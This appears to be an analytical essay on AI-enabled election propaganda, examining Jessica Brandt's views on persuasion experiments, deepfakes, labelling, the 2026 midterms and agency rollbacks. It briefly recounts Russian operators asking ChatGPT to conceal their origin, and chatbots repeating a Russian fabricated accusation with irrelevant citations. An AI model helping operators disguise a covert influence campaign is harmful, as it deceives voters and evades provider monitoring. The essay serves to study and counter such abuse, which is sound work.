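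One part of the work resembles the message testing that Brandt expected from China. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict which replies would change people's minds. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This made open-source models 2.3 points more persuasive, but the leading commercial ones only about 0.6 points more. It also made a small open-source model at least as persuasive as a 2024 version of GPT-4o. But the model that chose the replies was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, so the method still depended on a commercial system. The researchers could also ask people what they believed after each conversation, whereas a foreign propagandist usually sees only clicks and shares.

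Chatbots have since become more persuasive than very skilled people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who had picked the issues and spent about eight hours preparing. The AI shifted people's views 4.6 points further. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human reply length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching.

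These results weaken the sceptics' argument that persuasion is hard, at least when people stay in the conversation. Participants in the 2025 experiments stayed for nine minutes on average, but they had signed up for a paid survey. Hackenburg and colleagues doubted that many people would sustain such demanding discussions in other settings. A short reply under a post on X also has little room for the large amount of information that gave the AI its advantage.

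Brandt's main example of where tailored propaganda may be heading is GoLaxy, a Chinese company. Researchers at Vanderbilt University made its internal documents public in 2025. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI, Espionage, and Influence, With Jessica Brandt*, a podcast from November 2025, she said the company had built profiles of more than a hundred members of Congress and was using AI to write more sophisticated content. She added that the company acknowledges in the documents that it worked for the Chinese government. The intelligence agencies had similarly reported in ODNI's *Election Security Update as of Late-July 2024* that an unnamed Chinese technology company was helping Beijing produce covert content that connected with local audiences.

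The documents are good evidence of what GoLaxy wants to do and says it can do, but they are not evidence that its approach works. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy had seen no compelling sign of the kind of campaign the papers describe.

The weak effect of personalisation doesn't refute Brandt's argument about China. In the British experiments, a model given no information about the participant could still produce fluent arguments about British politics. Chinese propagandists have often lacked that basic familiarity with American audiences, and a language model can supply some of it without profiles of individual people.

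### Calling real evidence fake

The best experiments on the liar's dividend support only part of the theory. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2023) reports five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read about real scandals involving politicians or, in some versions, watched video of them. Some then saw the politician falsely dismiss the story as misinformation or a deepfake, either by suggesting that nobody can tell what is true any more or by accusing opponents of a smear. Both tactics increased support for the politician across party lines when the scandal was reported in writing, and they worked better than apologising or saying nothing. They were largely ineffective against video. In one experiment, a fact-check removed the benefit.

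This is a problem for Brandt's argument, because deepfakes are supposed to make the excuse believable, and politicians could always call a newspaper story false. It fits the view of Simon and colleagues that the tactic depends less on technology than on partisanship and trust in the speaker. They point out that Donald Trump questioned the authenticity of the "Access Hollywood" tape years before ChatGPT existed.

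The result for video may not last. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) consider it inconclusive and see some signs that accusing opponents works against video too. In *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes* (2024), Schiff and colleagues described deepfake claims as currently weak against video, and AI video has improved a great deal since. They also didn't test audio. In Argentina's 2023 election, a presidential candidate dismissed scandalous recordings of her choice for economy minister as possible AI fakes, and when Brookings described the case, nobody had established whether they were fake.

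Brandt's larger fear was that people would stop believing in truth at all. Schiff and colleagues found no fall in general trust in the media, but a single survey can't measure the effect of hearing such excuses for years. Although Simon and Altay are sceptical about AI, they cite an analysis of studies covering more than 194,000 people in 40 countries, which found that people were good at recognising false news but too inclined to doubt true news. That suggests Brandt was right to worry more about disbelief than gullibility, though it doesn't show that AI is the cause.

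### Who is behind it

By November 2025, after leaving government, Brandt said she was "at least as worried" about China improving its propaganda through repeated testing as about deepfakes. Her emphasis had changed more than her view, since she had said in 2023 that such testing might be "transformative or at least impactful". She now put much more weight on attribution. Policymakers had kept asking her whether content was real or synthetic, but she thought it mattered more whether a foreign government was behind it and what that government wanted. For an intelligence agency, that foreign link separates a security threat from Americans' protected speech. Whether content is synthetic doesn't settle the matter, because a covert Russian campaign can use a genuine photograph and an American can lawfully post an AI-generated cartoon.

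By that standard, an operation with a small audience can still be a serious problem. Brandt said that commercial firms were making attribution harder and that AI helped them do the work. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy found a possible example in X accounts that used the methods of Sneer Review, an operation that is probably Chinese. The accounts pushed pro-China, anti-China and pro-Russian messages, which suggests a company serving several clients at once.

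The Burke Institute case is mixed evidence on how serious the change is. A few real people in Israel may have represented the institute at conferences, and OpenAI couldn't determine how they were connected to the operators in Russia. But OpenAI found the operation because those operators used ChatGPT, where they wrote in Russian and asked it to hide any sign that they were Russian. If they had run an open-source model on their own computers, OpenAI would have had no record of their prompts.

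## What Brandt asks of platforms, AI developers and governments

In 2023 Brandt said much more about the dangers than about what to do. She assigned tasks in one paragraph of her statement to the Senate forum (Brookings, 2023), without naming an agency, law or deadline. She wrote that governments, AI developers and civil society should build norms for the responsible use of generative AI. The technical community should keep working on content provenance, meaning technical records or marks that show where a piece of media came from and how it was altered. Platforms should write moderation policies that also help users see where material comes from. Journalists and researchers should hold everyone to account and keep exposing influence operations, whether or not the operators use AI.

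She had been more specific two months earlier, in the Council on Foreign Relations podcast. She wanted the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law, to make sure its disclosure rules for political ads covered paid influencers who might be using generative AI. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, could help election officials defend themselves against better phishing. Social media companies could verify the accounts of trustworthy sources of election information, an idea she had promoted for some time. She said candidates should promise not to use "weaponized information". She advised citizens to get voting information from local election boards and established news outlets, and to pause before sharing a post that makes them angry.

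Brandt admitted that all of these ideas "have holes in them" and said she wanted them used together for that reason. Each falls short in different cases. A disclosure rule reaches an American influencer who obeys the law but not a Russian operator who ignores it. A voter can learn where to vote from a verified account, but it won't help her judge a leaked recording. Brandt also thought it unreasonable to rely on media literacy alone against the intelligence services of hostile states.

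Most of her proposals add information to content instead of removing it, which she described as helping people "make their own judgments". This fits her diagnosis. If the worst damage is that citizens stop believing they can find out what is true, deleting posts does little to repair it and may make them more suspicious.

### Labels

Lindsay asked whether technology could solve the problem, since Google DeepMind had recently announced a watermark for AI-generated images. Brandt supported such work but thought getting watermarks adopted would be harder than inventing them, because many platforms would have to build systems that use the marks and the public would have to understand what they mean. She also warned that detection tools were poor, and that if a platform labels some synthetic content and misses the rest, people may assume the unlabeled content is authentic.

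Experimental evidence supports this worry. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Gordon Pennycook, Adam Bear and colleagues showed Americans true and false headlines. Without any warnings, participants would have considered sharing about 30% of the false ones. When the researchers put warnings on some of the false headlines, the figure fell to 16% for those but rose to 36% for the unmarked false ones. Participants apparently took a missing warning to mean that someone had checked the story. The effect disappeared when the researchers also marked some true headlines as verified, which lends some support to Brandt's verified accounts. The effect may be smaller for AI labels, because they indicate only how something was made, while the warnings in the study marked stories as false.

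Labelling everything would also have limits. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Isabel Gallegos, Chen Shani and colleagues (2025) had 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an AI model had written it, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing. Nearly everyone who saw a label believed it. The messages moved opinion by almost 10 percentage points on average, and the labels made no significant difference to that. This suggests that labels may not make AI-written propaganda less persuasive. The finding is less relevant to deepfakes, because a recording of something that never happened is worthless as evidence once people know it is synthetic, while an argument can be sound whoever wrote it.

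Brandt also asked which alterations should count. She saw a spectrum from retouching a photograph to generating a whole scene to keep people from voting, and she thought the difficult questions about it weren't really technical.

### Campaigns in the 2026 midterms

Brandt's hopes for norms have fared worse. In 2023 Lindsay noted the backlash against Ron DeSantis's presidential campaign for posting AI-generated images of Donald Trump embracing Anthony Fauci, the government scientist whom many Republicans disliked. He asked whether norms might restrain mainstream politicians. Brandt thought they could in part, because the public can punish irresponsible campaigns, but she expected some politicians to use their rule-breaking to appeal to voters.

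Three years later, AI-generated ads were a major campaign expense. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* that by October 11 the Wesleyan Media Project, an academic group that tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI. The group had detected less than $50,000 of spending on such ads in 2024. Deck (2026) reports in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* that spending had reached $187 million by the vote.

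More than 70% of the 220 videos carried no disclosure that they used AI. The true share may be higher. Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) explains that the researchers found ads partly by searching for AI disclaimers, which is bound to turn up labelled ads more easily than unlabelled ones.

These totals include ads that used AI only to replace stock footage of a handshake, so they don't measure deception. But some were the kind of ad Brandt had hoped the public would punish. In the Texas Senate race, Republican Ken Paxton's campaign ran an ad showing an AI-generated version of his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering a monologue about God and gender that he never gave.

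Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan project, told Rogelberg that campaigns had held back earlier because they worried about ethics and how their own voters would react. That suggests a norm had some force in 2024. It weakened first among Republicans, who accounted for 88% of the spending. Ridout's explanation is that Republican voters were more likely to accept AI ads because their leaders had championed the technology. Brandt's argument didn't account for the fact that a backlash restrains a campaign only when it comes from people whose votes the campaign needs.

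Law has filled little of the gap. Dale Leal (2026) notes in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* that no federal rules governed AI in political ads as of late October. More than 30 states had passed laws by June 2026, according to the legal summary *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), and most large platforms also have disclosure rules. The most common state laws require a disclaimer on deepfakes, so other AI-generated content, such as a handshake, may not need a label. Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, attribute much of the missing disclosure to this patchwork of rules.

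### The agencies she relied on

The FEC never wrote the kind of rule Brandt wanted. In September 2024 it declined a request from the advocacy group Public Citizen to start a rulemaking on AI. It said instead that the existing ban on fraudulently posing as another candidate's campaign applied regardless of the technology used. That interpretation did not address paid influencers. In spring 2025 the commission lost the quorum it needs to make rules.

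In February 2025, CISA put employees who worked on election disinformation on leave and ended funding for the information-sharing centre that passed warnings about cyber threats to local election offices. The same month, Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force. In August 2025, Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, announced that she would wind down the Foreign Malign Influence Center, which Brandt had run, and move its remaining functions elsewhere in her office. In 2023, Brandt had cited both this centre and the FBI task force as signs of the country's progress since 2016.

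Lindsay wrote in CFR's *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?* (2026) that the second Trump administration had rolled back many of the defences that three earlier administrations, including Trump's first, had built. Bond (2026) reports in *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* that researchers outside government were still watching and described Kremlin-backed groups returning to familiar tactics before the midterms. So some of Brandt's layers survived, but a new administration could easily remove the ones that depended on federal agencies. A law might not have protected them, since Gabbard dismantled most of the Foreign Malign Influence Center even though Congress had provided for it by statute.

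### When the government should speak

Brandt's time in office gave her a much more detailed answer on when officials should tell the public about a foreign operation, which she had barely addressed in 2023. In CFR's podcast *Are We Ready?*, which she recorded in November 2025, she described how senior career officials from several agencies had met to judge each piece of intelligence against criteria that the first Trump administration had set. The intelligence had to be credible, specific and actionable, and the activity had to be both foreign and malign.

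The officials also asked whether an announcement would help the adversary. Publicising an operation that almost nobody has noticed can give it an audience. They could instead warn the target privately, or warn the person the foreign government was using as a conduit.

Lindsay raised the main objection, that many Americans fear the government will end up suppressing lawful speech if it decides what counts as good information. Some believe it already has. Brandt replied that the government's proper role is to "reveal the hidden hand of the foreign adversary" and then let citizens decide. On this view, officials say who is behind a message without judging whether it is true. She added that the intelligence agencies don't monitor Americans' speech online and shouldn't, even though this means private companies often find an operation first.

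Her answer addresses the fear of an official arbiter of truth, but it leaves officials with considerable power. By saying that Russia is promoting an argument, the government can discredit Americans who sincerely hold it. The government also chooses which operations to reveal and when. The safeguards are the criteria and the independence of the people who apply them, and a president can bypass both. In July 2026, Trump alleged in a televised address that China had sought to influence the 2020 election. CFR points out that the Chinese actions he cited involved acquiring voter rolls legally.

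The public may also disbelieve an accurate warning. Brandt's remedy is "a chorus of voices", in which companies independently publish what they see and researchers and journalists follow the leads. Her precedent was the US government's release of intelligence about Russia's plans, including a possible pretext for war, before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. In the 2023 podcast, she told the Council on Foreign Relations that the release could not have worked without independent researchers, who checked the claims against commercial satellite images. She thought people would not have taken the government's word after the intelligence failures over Iraq.

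### Going on the offensive

Brandt had always said that Russia doesn't mind being caught, and exposure has little effect on such a government. By November 2025 she wanted Washington to penalize those behind disinformation campaigns as well as expose them. Asked whether new legislation was needed, she said the country needed an information strategy more than any single law. She said the strategy should use truthful information to expose corruption and abuses in authoritarian states, which are more vulnerable to such revelations than democracies. It should also use tools other than messaging, such as sanctions, intelligence sharing with allies and cyber operations against the computers that propagandists use.

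Brandt's example of a cyber operation comes from the 2018 midterms, when US Cyber Command reportedly knocked the Internet Research Agency offline for a few days. A website boasting of the agency's success still appeared on election day. Brandt says such measures slow influence operations and force those running them to rebuild, but don't stop them.

Brandt rules out covert American influence campaigns anywhere in the world. In *Iran’s Trolling Caught the U.S. Off Guard. Here’s How to Push Back* (2026), she says that the United States is "not good at them", that they damage the belief in truth that democracies need, and that somebody always finds out.

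That article covers a case that her earlier proposals hardly address. During the 2026 war between the United States and Iran, Iranian embassies mocked Trump on X, and pro-Iranian producers made AI-generated Lego-style videos in which Trump loses the war. Official Iranian accounts drew about 900 million views on X in the first 50 days. DT Next's *Strategic defiance*, which carries the text of Brandt's New York Times essay on the subject, reports that their posts were shared 76 million times in that period, up from 4.3 million in the previous 50 days.

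A deepfake label adds nothing to a video that shows the president as a Lego figure, because nobody mistakes it for real footage. When an embassy posts under its own name, officials have no concealed source to reveal. Brandt concedes that sanctions, exposure and disruption don't apply to open satire, though they still apply to hidden parts of the network. Explosive Media, the channel behind the Lego videos, first presented itself as independent, but its representative later called the Iranian regime "a customer".

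Brandt's answer shifted within a few weeks. The May essay called for American public messaging that was equally clever and shareable. In June she stressed how hard this would be, because the format rewards underdogs and the United States can't credibly pose as one. She proposed publicising Iran's repression and rebuilding America's overseas public broadcasters, which she said should also carry criticism of the United States. These are sensible long-term aims, but they wouldn't do much to counter a funny video in the short term. She also accepts that the videos' reach doesn't show that they persuaded anyone, so it's unclear how much of a response they need.

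### What she now asks of AI companies

In 2023 Brandt asked AI developers for little more than norms and provenance tools. In 2026 she mainly asks them to publish regular reports on how foreign operators misuse their products, as the large social media companies already do. She made this request in May and June, and again in September after OpenAI exposed the Burke Institute campaign.

AI companies can see parts of an operation that platforms and governments can't. The company behind a chatbot may see operators debugging code, drafting promotional material or writing performance reviews that list their achievements, while a platform sees the finished post. In the Burke case, OpenAI shared what it knew with Meta, which then disrupted related activity on Facebook and Instagram. Meta also found that the operators had tried to plant fake papers by invented authors on real academic hosting sites.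 Brandt argues that consistent reporting would let other companies act as Meta did, give researchers and journalists leads, and build a public record.

Brandt's call for routine, consistent reports from companies is probably her most practical proposal, since some companies already publish such reports and no official would have to judge anyone's speech. Its weakness is that the companies would be reporting on themselves, and Brandt doesn't say who would set the standard or check what a company left out. The reports also wouldn't cover operators who run open models on their own machines.

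Her newest request concerns what chatbots tell their users. On October 20, 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused Talarico of misconduct. More than 850,000 people viewed it within a day, before X suspended the account. Researchers linked it to Storm-1516, a Russian group known for fake whistleblower videos. Brandt writes in CFR's *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* that Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot were repeating the accusation the next morning. AI Overview cited sources that didn't mention the matter. Both companies had announced election safeguards in September.

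Brandt saw this as the same kind of data void that had helped state media in search results. She wants AI companies to have their chatbots display a warning when information is scarce or thinly sourced, especially near elections, as many search engines do. Unlike a deepfake label, this warning doesn't require the company to detect that the video is synthetic. The chatbot would only have to detect that almost no reliable source had reported the claim, but it would have to do so within hours, before the first rebuttals appeared.
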